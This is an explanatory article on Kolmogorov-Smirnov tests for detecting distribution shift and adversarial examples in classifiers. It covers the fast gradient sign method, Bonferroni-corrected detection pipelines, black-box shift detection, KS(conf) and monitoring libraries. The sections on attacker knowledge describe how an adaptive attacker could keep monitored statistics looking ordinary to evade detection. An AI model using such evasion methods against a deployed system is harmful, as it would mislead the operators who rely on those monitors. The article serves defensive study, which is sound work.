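# Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests for detecting adversarial inputs to machine-learning models

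## What is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and why run it on a model's inputs?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, is a statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from different distributions. Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov developed it in the 1930s. It measures the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions and does not require the numbers to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

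Engineers can use the test to monitor a machine-learning model's inputs. They compare a batch of incoming inputs with a reference sample of trusted data, usually held out from the model's training. The test works on single numbers, but an input is usually something larger, such as a picture, a stretch of radio signal or a text. Engineers therefore first compute one number from each input, called the monitored statistic, which might be the brightness of one pixel or the model's confidence in its answer. The monitor raises an alarm if the statistic's distribution in the batch differs enough from its distribution in the reference sample. Engineers hope some of these alarms will reveal an attack.

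### Shifts, accidental and deliberate

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the reference data and that of the incoming data, and much of it has nothing to do with attackers. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a traffic-light controller on one morning hour of traffic at a junction in Orem, Utah, and then ran it on other hours of the same day. The more the mix of traffic movements differed from that of the training hour, the smaller the share of cars that got through. Because the total number of cars also differed between hours, they ran simulations that changed only the mix, and throughput still fell.

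A traffic controller in this position gives no error message. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, and that a classifier given the wrong kind of input still returns a label. A test on the inputs can give a warning before anyone knows the correct labels. The warning indicates only that the inputs have changed, though, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that real data shift constantly, often without harm.

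An attacker can also cause a shift on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker takes an input x with its correct label y and computes the gradient of the model's training loss J with respect to each feature of x. The sign of each gradient shows whether raising or lowering that feature would make the model's answer worse. The attacker discards the gradients' sizes and moves every feature by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

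x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. No feature changes by more than ε, the perturbation size. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients, so the attack takes very little compute.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works because small changes to many pixels add up. For example, a linear model might multiply each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and sum the results. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05 and every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM at ε = 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9%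 of the digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered to attack it, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent, repeat small steps of this kind from a random starting point.

### Why attacked inputs might look different

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that attacked inputs must have a different distribution from the training data. They reasoned that if the two distributions were the same, the model would classify the attacked inputs correctly, so they would not be adversarial.

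This seems right when put in terms of error rates. If a model errs on 1% of ordinary images and 90% of attacked ones, the two sets of images can't have the same distribution, provided that the right label depends only on the image. But that difference is in the distribution of whole images, with all their pixels taken together. The argument doesn't show how large it is, or give any reason to expect a difference in the particular statistic that a KS test compares. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a test may need a very large sample, possibly an infinite one, when the distributions are close.

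*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific reasons for hope. Attacks push inputs away from the region where ordinary data lie, which changes how widely the classifier's internal features spread. Attacked inputs also tend to sit near the boundary between two classes, where a little random noise is enough to disturb those features.

In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) proposed the KS test as a defence for radio classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish three types of radio signal and plotted its softmax outputs, the probabilities it assigns to each class. The points for clean signals clustered at the corners, where one class has a probability near 1, while those for signals altered by FGSM scattered across the whole range. Neither plot showed clusters after only two passes through the training data, so the contrast depends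 on the classifier being well trained. It probably also depends on the attack and the model, since the digit network that was 97.6% confident in its mistakes would have shown much less contrast.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, doubted that adversarial examples have any intrinsic mark. One detector they examined found a large difference between natural and attacked MNIST digits, which they traced to the border of the image. Border pixels are nearly always exactly zero in natural MNIST images, and typical attacks make them slightly positive. This difference came from the way the dataset's makers had centred the digits, and the same method found no such difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An attacker could presumably avoid detection on MNIST too by leaving the border unchanged. More recently, experiments in *Beyond Marginal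 Monitoring* (2026) applied KS tests to several kinds of shift, and the adversarial kind was the hardest to detect.

So there is decent reason to expect attacked inputs to differ from ordinary ones in some way, but much less reason to expect any particular statistic to show the difference.

### The KS distance

The empirical distribution function of a sample gives, for each value t, the share of the sample that is at most t. On a graph it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, with a step at each data point. Let Fₙ be the staircase for a reference sample of n values, and Gₘ the staircase for a batch of m values. The KS distance D is the largest vertical gap between them:

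D = sup |Fₙ(t) − Gₘ(t)|

"Sup" is short for supremum, which here is the maximum over all values of t. D is 0 when the staircases coincide and 1 when every value in one sample lies below every value in the other.

Suppose the monitored statistic is a classifier's confidence. The reference sample has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and a batch of five incoming inputs gives generally lower values of 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. At t = 0.35, four of the five incoming values are at or below t, compared with one of the five reference values, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At t = 0.5, the gap is 1.0 − 0.4, also 0.6. No other t gives a wider gap, so D = 0.6.

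### From a distance to an alarm

Samples of five vary a lot, so a gap of 0.6 can arise by chance. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of getting a D at least as large as the one observed. Before looking at any data, the defender picks a cut-off α, often 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. The cut-off is therefore the false alarm rate the defender will accept for one test.

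For two small samples, one can find the p-value by counting. D depends only on the order in which reference and incoming values appear when sorted together. With five of each, there are 252 possible orderings. *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary* (Cui, Li and Liu, 2025) sets out the classical result that every ordering is equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the p-value is the fraction of the 252 orderings that give a D of 0.6 or more.

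We can draw each ordering as a walk that goes up one step for a reference value and down one for an incoming value. The walk starts and ends at height 0, and D is at least 0.6 when it touches +3 or −3. To count the walks that touch +3, we flip every step after the walk first reaches +3. It then ends at +6 instead of 0, which takes eight steps up and two down, in any of 45 orders. By symmetry, another 45 walks touch −3. No ten-step walk can touch both and still return to 0, so the total is 90. The p-value is 90/252, or about 0.36, which is too high to raise an alarm.

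The same counting gives the p-value for every D that is possible with five values a side:

| D | Orderings with a D at least this large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 |

At α = 0.05, the test therefore raises an alarm only when the two samples are completely separated. The true false alarm rate is 0.8%, well under the 5% the defender was willing to accept, because D changes in steps of 0.2 and the next lower cut-off would push the rate above 5%.

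This count does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Cubing every confidence would change the values but not their order, so D and the p-value would stay the same. Viehmann (2021) points out in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* that the test uses only ranks. The same threshold therefore works for every continuous distribution, whether the monitored statistic is a confidence or a signal strength.

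The standard thresholds assume continuous data, which rules out ties. Pixel values in a digital photograph have only 256 levels, so ties are very common. With ties, the thresholds produce fewer false alarms than α allows, but they also reduce the test's power, which is the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ. A permutation test handles ties properly by shuffling the pooled data many times to see how large D gets by chance.

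It also matters that the defender compares two samples. The one-sample test compares data with a curve, and its usual threshold is unreliable if that curve was fitted to the same data. Cui and colleagues simulated this by fitting a bell curve to 100 normally distributed values at a time. The usual 5% threshold rejected in 0.0% of 2,000 runs, because fitting had already brought the curve close to the data.

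The threshold falls as the samples grow. Smirnov's large-sample formula puts the 5% threshold at about 1.358 × √((n + m)/(nm)), or roughly 0.061 with 1,000 values in each sample. The test then raises an alarm if, at any confidence level t, the shares of the two samples at or below t differ by a little over six percentage points. The gap of 0.6 that was not significant with five values would be about ten times this threshold. The formula is unreliable for small samples. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a standard Python implementation, attempts the exact count when both samples have fewer than 10,000 values and uses the large-sample formula otherwise.

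### What the p-value does not mean

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value of 0.36 therefore does not mean there is a 36% chance that the two samples share a distribution. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* calls this common mistake the "inverse fallacy".

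To calculate the probability that a batch contains an attack, the defender would also need to know how common attacks are and how often the test detects them. Suppose one batch in 1,000 contains an attack, the test detects 90% of those, and α is 0.05. Out of 100,000 batches, the test would flag 90 attacked ones and 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real, even though every alarm has a p-value of 0.05 or less.

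In their radio paper, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller mistakenly describe the p-value as the "confidence" that two sets of values share a distribution. They therefore expected a comparison of clean signals with other clean signals to give a p-value close to 1, and closer still with more data. But when both samples are clean, the p-value is about as likely to be 0.1 as 0.9, however large the samples are. Their own clean comparisons, one for each of four signal types with 50 signals in each sample, gave p-values of 0.67, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.02. This much variation is normal, and the last value would have been a false alarm at α = 0.05. Their main finding still holds, since the matching comparisons with attacked signals gave p-values of a few millionths at most.

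A high p-value does not show that a batch is clean either. In the worked example, the incoming confidences were visibly lower, but five values in each sample were too few to distinguish a real drop from chance. A low p-value, as Greenland and colleagues stress, is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation, including the assumption that the values are independent draws, but it cannot show which assumption failed. An alarm might therefore come from an attack, a new camera, or a batch full of near-duplicates.

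### Batches and single inputs

A KS test can give evidence that a batch of inputs as a whole has a different distribution from the reference sample, but it cannot identify which inputs are responsible. Grosse and colleagues call this the main limitation of statistical tests, and compare it to learning that an intruder is on a network without learning where. If the test flags a batch of 1,000 inputs, several hundred of them may be ordinary.

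The test can also miss a harmful input, which is worse for a defender who fears one well-placed attack. Changing a single value in a batch of 1,000 moves D by at most 0.001, and the threshold is 0.061. The test therefore can't detect one adversarial stop sign among 1,000 clean ones, however badly the model misreads it.

Shrinking the batch does not avoid this. The test can still be computed on a batch of one, but it then only checks whether that value lies at an extreme of the reference sample. At α = 0.05, about one clean input in twenty would fail, and an adversarial example with a typical value would pass.

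Zhou and colleagues describe a suitable way to use a batch test, in which the defender keeps a queue of recent queries and runs the test each time the queue fills, or on a sliding window. An alarm then switches on other defences or sends the traffic to a person for inspection. By then, the model may already have answered every query in the batch.

### Three kinds of attacker

How useful such a monitor is depends on the attacker. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine-learning systems partly by what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner did the same when they tested detectors. For a KS test, it is enough to distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

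Some attackers aim only to fool the model and ignore the test, often because they don't know it is there. Plain FGSM is one such attack. Carlini and Wagner treat detecting these attacks as the minimum standard, because a detector that fails here will fail against all other attackers too. The radio experiment used this kind of attacker to evaluate the test.

Another attacker knows that some test exists but not which statistic it monitors. This attacker can try to avoid detection by using smaller perturbations or putting fewer adversarial examples in each batch. Carlini and Wagner consider a better-informed attacker, who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it. This attacker builds a similar system and attacks that, relying on the tendency of adversarial examples that fool one model to fool another.

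The most dangerous attacker knows the monitored statistic and can compute it for every input before sending it. An attacker who knows only that a test exists is also adaptive, meaning they choose inputs with the detector in mind, but knowing the statistic makes evasion far easier. The statistic's values only have to look ordinary as a group, so the attack can raise the value for one input if it lowers the value for another.

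Rabanser and colleagues proposed running KS tests on a compressed version of each input. They recognized that many different inputs compress to the same numbers, so it is trivial to construct a shift that leaves those numbers unchanged, which the tests would miss. They guessed that such shifts would be very rare unless someone caused them deliberately, and wrote that their approach was "not put forth as a defense against worst-case adversarial attacks".

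## How is a one-dimensional test applied to images, signals and text?

A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixel values, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. The KS test can't compare such inputs directly, because images have no natural order from lowest to highest. Multidimensional tests exist, but Rabanser and colleagues note that the usual ones scale badly with the amount of data and lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

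The main design decision is which statistic or statistics to monitor. A defender can test every raw feature separately, a few dozen summary numbers, each of the classifier's outputs, or only the classifier's confidence in its answer. The test can detect only changes that alter the chosen statistics.

### A summary can hide a shift but cannot create one

Suppose a function f maps each input x to a number f(x). For any value t, the inputs with f(x) ≤ t form a set. If the reference inputs and the incoming inputs have the same distribution, they fall into that set with the same probability. This is true for every t, so f(x) also has the same distribution for both. Sun and Lampert (2018) use this argument in *KS(conf)*, a method for monitoring image classifiers, to conclude that testing a network's outputs instead of its inputs cannot add false alarms.

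The reverse does not hold, because many different inputs can have the same value of f. If f is average brightness, a batch of plain grey squares looks the same as a batch of black-and-white chequerboards. For the journal version of *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2019) mirrored 100,000 photographs from left to right and ran a KS test on the confidences of five networks. The test did not reliably raise an alarm for any of the networks, even with batches of 10,000 mirrored images. This hidden shift was probably harmless, since the networks had presumably learned to treat mirror images alike, but an attacker would look for a harmful one.

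The guarantee against extra false alarms also requires that f treat both samples alike. A classifier usually gives higher confidence to its training images than to new ones. If the defender used training images as the reference sample, a clean batch would have lower confidences and might raise an alarm. The reference sample should therefore be held out from training.

### The detection pipeline

Rabanser and colleagues set out a general procedure that works with any choice of f:

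1. Divide the trusted data into a training part and a held-out reference sample. For MNIST, they used 50,000 and 10,000 images.
2. Use the training part to fit a function that reduces each input to K numbers.
3. Apply this function to every reference input and every input in the batch.
4. Run a two-sample KS test on each of the K numbers separately, which gives K p-values.
5. Raise an alarm for the whole batch if the smallest p-value is below α/K.

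The division by K in the last step is the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the chance of a false alarm would grow with the number of tests. A defender who ran 32 independent tests at α = 0.05 each would get at least one false alarm on 81% of clean batches.

On a clean batch, each of the K tests has a probability of at most α/K of giving a p-value below the cut-off, so the expected number of false alarms is at most K × α/K, or α. The probability of at least one false alarm can't be larger than the expected number, so the correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α.

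This argument holds even if the tests are not independent, because expected values add up however the tests are related. That matters here because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and a classifier's output probabilities must sum to 1, so tests on them can be dependent. Rabanser and colleagues chose the Bonferroni correction because less cautious ways of combining p-values typically require assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

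The correction makes each test less sensitive. With Smirnov's large-sample formula, we can work out how much larger the KS distance D has to be when there are 1,000 values in each sample and α is 0.05:

| Number of tests (K) | Cut-off for each p-value | D needed for an alarm | Data needed to detect the same gap, compared with one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 1.0 times |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 1.6 times |
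| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.085 | 1.9 times |
| 784 | 0.000064 | 0.102 | 2.8 times |
| 3,072 | 0.000016 | 0.108 | 3.2 times |

The gap required for an alarm grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of tests. Testing every value in a CIFAR-10 image separately therefore requires less than twice the gap that a single test does.

However, the correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related. With ten identical tests, the true false alarm rate would be 0.5% instead of 5%, and the defender would needlessly lose power. The rule also uses only the smallest p-value, so weak evidence from many features does not add up. For example, a batch in which all 32 p-values were 0.01 would raise no alarm.

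Very small samples can make an alarm impossible. With five values in each sample, the p-value can't go below about 0.008. With ten tests, an alarm requires a p-value below 0.005, so a batch of five could never raise one against a reference sample of five.

### Which numbers to test

The simplest method skips the reduction and tests every raw feature. Rabanser and colleagues did this with the sixes in MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers generally assume to have the same distribution. They found a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected cut-off of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but their analysis suggested that this difference does not harm a classifier.

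A single pixel says little about what a picture shows, though. The alternatives combine many pixels into each number:

- **Principal components** are weighted sums of the pixels, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible. On CIFAR-10, 32 of them captured about 80% of the variance. A shift confined to the remaining 20% would not affect the tests.
- **Random projections** are also weighted sums, but their weights are random and mostly zero. They are quicker to compute and need no fitting.
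- **Autoencoder codes** come from a neural network with two halves. An encoder compresses the image to a short list of numbers, here 32, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Rabanser and colleagues also tried an encoder with random, untrained weights.
- **Softmax outputs**, the classifier's own class probabilities, give ten numbers for each image in MNIST or CIFAR-10.

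They compared these options on simulated shifts that included random noise, rotated images, missing classes and FGSM attacks. The table gives the share of shifts that the KS tests detected, averaged over both datasets, for different numbers of incoming images:

| Numbers tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
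| Random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

These averages combine obvious shifts with very faint ones, so a defender can't use them to estimate how often the test would detect a particular attack. They are more useful for comparing the options. The softmax outputs did best at every batch size, while the other reductions had little advantage over raw pixels once the batch reached 1,000 images. With 10,000 images, principal components did clearly worse than raw pixels, perhaps because they discarded variation that contained some of the shifts.

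The Python library Alibi Detect implements this pipeline, and its tutorial *Kolmogorov-Smirnov data drift detector on CIFAR-10* suggests one reason for the softmax outputs' success. The tutorial compares a reference sample of 5,000 clean photographs with 10,000 corrupted ones. The first comparison uses 32 numbers per photograph from an untrained encoder.

The encoder's numbers were much more sensitive to brightening the images than to pixelating them, although pixelating did far more harm to the classifier. Brightening lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92.8% to 89.1%, but most of the encoder's 32 p-values were so small that the software printed them as zero. Pixelating cut accuracy to 36.7%, but only one p-value fell below the corrected cut-off of 0.0016.

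The order reversed when the tests used the classifier's ten softmax outputs. All ten p-values for the pixelated images printed as zero. Only one did for the brighter images, and the other nine ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³³. Both corruptions still raised an alarm, so the softmax tests did not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. But a defender who cares about wrong answers has good reason to monitor values closely connected to the answers, such as softmax outputs.

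### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection (BBSD) tests a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They imagine a classifier that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the months after August it predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients, and in January for 5%. Since the classifier is the same, the increase must come from a change in its inputs.

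Lipton and colleagues wanted to know when such a change in the predictions reveals a change in the true labels. They assumed label shift, which means that the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class look the same as before. In this case, pneumonia spreads, but the X-rays of people with pneumonia keep the same distribution, and so do those of healthy people. If ŷ is the predicted label and y the true one, the share of each prediction in the new data is

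q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) · q(y)

where the sum runs over the true classes. Here p(ŷ | y) is how often the classifier gives the answer ŷ for members of class y, which the defender can measure on old data, and q(y) is the unknown new share of class y.

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 0.1% of patients are sick, it flags about 10.1% of all patients. If 5% are sick, it flags 14%. The predictions shift because the labels do, even though most flagged patients are healthy. A classifier that flagged 10% of both groups could not reveal the shift, since it would flag 10% of patients however many were sick.

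With more classes, the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each predicted label, must similarly be invertible. Every class in the new data must also appear in the old data. Lipton and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of true labels does. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, although a better one gives the test more power.

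Adversarial examples violate the main assumption because an attack changes what the inputs within a class look like, so the theorem does not guarantee that a defender will detect them. For example, if an attack turned as many threes into eights as eights into threes, the shares of the predicted labels would stay the same.

Rabanser and colleagues found that BBSD often works anyway, especially with the full softmax outputs. Across their simulated shifts with 1,000 images, KS tests on those outputs detected 70% of the shifts, while a chi-squared test on the predicted labels alone detected 46%. They used a chi-squared test for the labels, which compares how often each category occurs, because a KS test needs ordered values and class names have no order. The softmax outputs probably do better because they can change even when the predicted class stays the same.

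### One test on the confidence: KS(conf)

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 softmax outputs, and testing each one would require a large Bonferroni correction. KS(conf) tests only the largest output, the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, so it needs no correction. The method also needs no access to the network's internals, so it works with a commercial model that returns only a label and a confidence.

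In the calibration step, the defender runs the classifier on n trusted images and sorts the confidences from lowest to highest as Z₁, …, Zₙ. Sun and Lampert recommend doing this when the system is first installed, while an expert can make sure that conditions are normal. They then estimate the cumulative distribution function F by joining the sorted points with straight lines. For a confidence p between Zₖ and Zₖ₊₁,

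F(p) = k/(n + 1) + (p − Zₖ) / ((n + 1)(Zₖ₊₁ − Zₖ))

with Z₀ = 0 and Zₙ₊₁ = 1. The formula requires the confidences to be distinct, so they suggest breaking any ties with a little random noise.

The next step replaces each new confidence Z with Z′ = F(Z), roughly the share of trusted images with a lower confidence. A confidence equal to the trusted median becomes 0.5. If the new confidences have the same distribution as the trusted ones, the converted values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The 2018 preprint mistakenly calls F the "inverse" cumulative distribution function, which would turn a share into a confidence. The journal version uses the correct name.

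To test a batch of m images, the monitor sorts the converted values and finds the largest gap between their staircase and the straight line from 0 to 1. The staircase jumps from (k − 1)/m to k/m at the kth value, so it is enough to check both sides of each jump:

D = max over k of { Z′ₖ − (k − 1)/m, k/m − Z′ₖ }

The monitor raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold of about

√(−0.5 · ln(α/2) / m)

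For α = 0.01 and m = 1,000, the critical value is 0.051. Sorting the batch and looking up the converted values takes far less time than running the network.

We can try this on the earlier example, with reference confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and a batch of 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. The batch converts to 0.08, 0.13, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.42. All five values are at or below 0.42, where an even spread would have only 42% of them, so D is 0.58, very close to the 0.6 from the two-sample test. But the exact 5% threshold for a batch of five is 0.563, so KS(conf) would raise an alarm, whereas the two-sample test, with a p-value of 0.36, would not.

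The disagreement arises because KS(conf) is a one-sample test. It treats F as the exact distribution of trusted confidences and ignores the chance variation in the reference sample. This is reasonable when the reference sample is much larger than the batch, but not when it has only five images. Sun and Lampert used 50,000 reference images for batches of 1,000, which makes the threshold only about 1% too low. If the reference sample were the same size as the batch, a test set to a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 31%. A defender with little trusted data should use the two-sample threshold instead.

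### Showing an operator what might be wrong

An alarm about a batch of 1,000 images leaves a human operator with many images to check. The 2018 version of KS(conf) therefore has an optional filtering step that picks out a few images that are more likely than average to be unusual.

To show the operator w images, the filter divides the range from 0 to 1 into m/w (rounded up) equal bins and counts the converted values in each. It then picks w images at random from the fullest bin. With 1,000 images and w = 10, there are 100 bins, and a clean batch would have about ten images in each. If one bin contains 40, roughly 30 of them are probably there because of the shift, so about three-quarters of the images shown should be unusual.

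Sun and Lampert tested this on batches that mixed ordinary photographs with pictures of unfamiliar animals. The filter consistently did better than choosing images at random. Showing the ten images with the lowest confidence worked very well for bats but did worse than chance for blue whales and bobcats. Even a good selection contains some ordinary images, so the filter helps the operator decide where to start looking but doesn't classify individual inputs.

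### How KS(conf) did on unfamiliar images

The main experiments used five networks that could recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They ranged from SqueezeNet and MobileNet25, which are small enough for mobile devices, to NASNetAlarge, one of the most accurate image classifiers of the time. Sun and Lampert gave the networks only non-adversarial images, including pictures of ten kinds of animal outside those classes and frames from videos.

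With batches of 1,000 and α = 0.01, KS(conf) detected every source of unfamiliar images on all five networks, in essentially all of 10,000 random batches. In the journal version, an alternative test that raises an alarm when a batch's average confidence is too low missed every batch of blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep.

A test for low averages can't detect the bobcats, because the networks were more confident about them than about the familiar images, despite never having learned the class. Sun and Lampert also tried a version that flagged averages that were too low or too high. It detected all the bobcat and seal batches, but only 80% of the sheep batches and 43% of the blue whale batches. The KS test compares the whole distribution, so it can also detect a change in the spread of confidences when the average stays similar.

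The test also detects a frozen camera in this way. If a batch consists of copies of one image, every confidence is the same, and the empirical distribution function rises from 0 to 1 in a single jump. D is then at least 0.5, well above the 1% threshold of 0.29 for a batch of 30, even if the image is ordinary.

A single image would not have been enough for any of these tests. When the researchers mixed the ten animals together, the distribution of confidences overlapped heavily with the normal one. They calculated that no test of one image's confidence could have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false alarm rate. Over a batch of images, a small difference in the distribution can add up to strong evidence.

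The batch size the test needs depends a lot on the network. For one moderate level of blur, batches of 30 were enough with SqueezeNet, while NASNetAlarge needed 300. NASNetAlarge was generally the least affected by simulated camera faults, but this did not always mean its predictions were good. When the images contained only random black and white pixels, it labelled them all "window screen", with higher average confidence than for real photographs. A defender therefore has to check how the monitored statistic behaves on the model in use. Sun and Lampert also acknowledge that an attacker who can keep the confidences unchanged would defeat any test of this kind.

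### Signals and text

Testing raw features makes sense for centred digits, where a given pixel has roughly the same role in every image. It makes less sense for a radio recording that can start at any moment, because the hundredth measurement has no fixed role. The hundredth word of a document has no fixed role either, and it is not a number.

One solution is to apply the test to a classifier's outputs. Networks that classify radio signals or film reviews have softmax outputs, as image classifiers do, so BBSD and KS(conf) need no changes. Another solution is to apply the test to simple properties of the input, such as the strength of a signal or the length of a text.

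Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* page, in the Alibi Detect documentation, recommends using embeddings to detect changes in the meaning of text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. The defender generally compresses this list further, then runs one KS test on each number in the result. Seldon cautions that this is not strictly a test of the text's own distribution, because the result also depends on the embedding model's training. If that model gives two kinds of text the same embedding, the KS tests can't detect the difference.

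### What monitoring software offers

Defenders can use Seldon's Alibi Detect library instead of programming these steps from scratch. It closely follows the pipeline of Rabanser and colleagues and has untrained autoencoders and softmax outputs built in. Its *alibi_detect.cd.ks* reference page lists the defaults as a significance level of 0.05, two-sided tests and the Bonferroni correction.

Users can replace the Bonferroni correction with one based on the false discovery rate. This compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the second smallest with 2α/K, and so on, and raises an alarm if any of them is low enough. It can therefore combine moderate evidence from many features. The batch with 32 p-values of 0.01 would raise an alarm, because the largest only has to be below 0.05. Unlike Bonferroni's, however, this correction's guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between the tests.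 DataEval, another Python library, offers the same two corrections.

Other tools focus on tabular data, where each column is already a single number or category. One of them, Evidently, uses the KS test by default for numerical columns when the reference sample has at most 1,000 rows. For larger samples it switches to distance measures with a fixed threshold of 0.1. The switch avoids alarms about trivial differences, which a KS test will detect if it has enough data. But with a fixed threshold, collecting more data no longer helps the monitor detect a small attack.

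Evidently also lets users flag a whole dataset as drifted when a chosen share of its columns, such as half, has drifted, whereas under the Bonferroni rule one strongly altered column is enough. An attacker who changed three of twenty columns would not trigger a 50% rule, although the results for individual columns might still reveal the change.

NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* describes a KS test applied to each column separately. The test stores the reference data in full if there are fewer than 10,000 rows, and otherwise summarises the data in bins to save space. TrustyAI's *Drift metrics* lists the KS test alongside two other measures of drift.

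Microsoft includes the two-sample KS test in its cloud service, as described in *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*. Customers can apply it to a model's inputs or predictions, but the built-in version supports only tabular data. Microsoft recommends using validation data as the reference for predictions, which avoids a model's unusually high confidence on its training data.

These tools are mostly designed to detect ordinary drift, but the Alibi Detect tutorial includes one setup for detecting attacks. An autoencoder trained on normal images is used to compute an "adversarial score" for each input, and a single KS test compares the batch's scores with those of the reference sample. The score is meant to respond to changes that damage the classifier's performance, so it is itself an attack detector for individual inputs, and the KS test uses these scores to judge the batch as a whole.

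## How small a change can the test detect?

The KS test's threshold falls as the samples grow, but the defender needs about four times as much data to detect a gap half as large.

This lets us estimate the batch size before running any experiment. The estimates below are derived from classical results, with simple made-up cases to show the scale. They are not measurements of real attacks.

### How far a staircase strays by chance

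Suppose someone draws n independent values from a distribution with cumulative distribution function F, and let Fₙ be their empirical distribution function. In 1956, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that large gaps between Fₙ and F are exponentially rare, but they left one constant in their bound unspecified. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. This gives the modern form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality:

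P(sup |Fₙ(t) − F(t)| > s) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ns²)

With 1,000 values, for example, the probability that the staircase differs from F by more than 0.05 at any point is at most 2 · exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The inequality holds for every sample size and every F. Reeve (2024) notes in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* that an older result of Smirnov's rules out a better leading term. Solving the inequality for s gives the threshold that KS(conf) uses.

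A two-sample test needs its own version, because both staircases vary. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, studied the natural candidate. For a reference sample of n values and a batch of m values from the same continuous distribution, it is

P(D ≥ s) ≤ 2 · exp(−2s² · nm/(n + m))

They proved that this holds for samples of equal size with at least 458 values each. For smaller samples of equal size, the 2 must be replaced by a slightly larger number, and 2.17 is enough once each sample has at least four values. For samples of unequal size, they checked every pair of sizes up to 200 by computer. The inequality failed only when both samples had three values or fewer, and they conjecture that it also holds for larger samples of unequal size.

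Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for s gives the test's threshold:

c(α) · √((n + m)/(nm)), where c(α) = √(½ · ln(2/α))

At α = 0.05, c is 1.358, the same constant as in Smirnov's large-sample formula. They match because Smirnov's formula is an infinite series whose first term is the DKW bound, and the later terms are negligible when α is small. With at least 458 values in each sample, the threshold therefore guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, not just approximately 5%. Even with 100 values in each sample, Wei and Dudley's results limit the rate to about 5.02%.

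For very small samples, an exact formula extends the earlier count of orderings to any equal sample size. The probability that D is at least k/n is

2 · [C(2n, n + k) − C(2n, n + 2k) + C(2n, n + 3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

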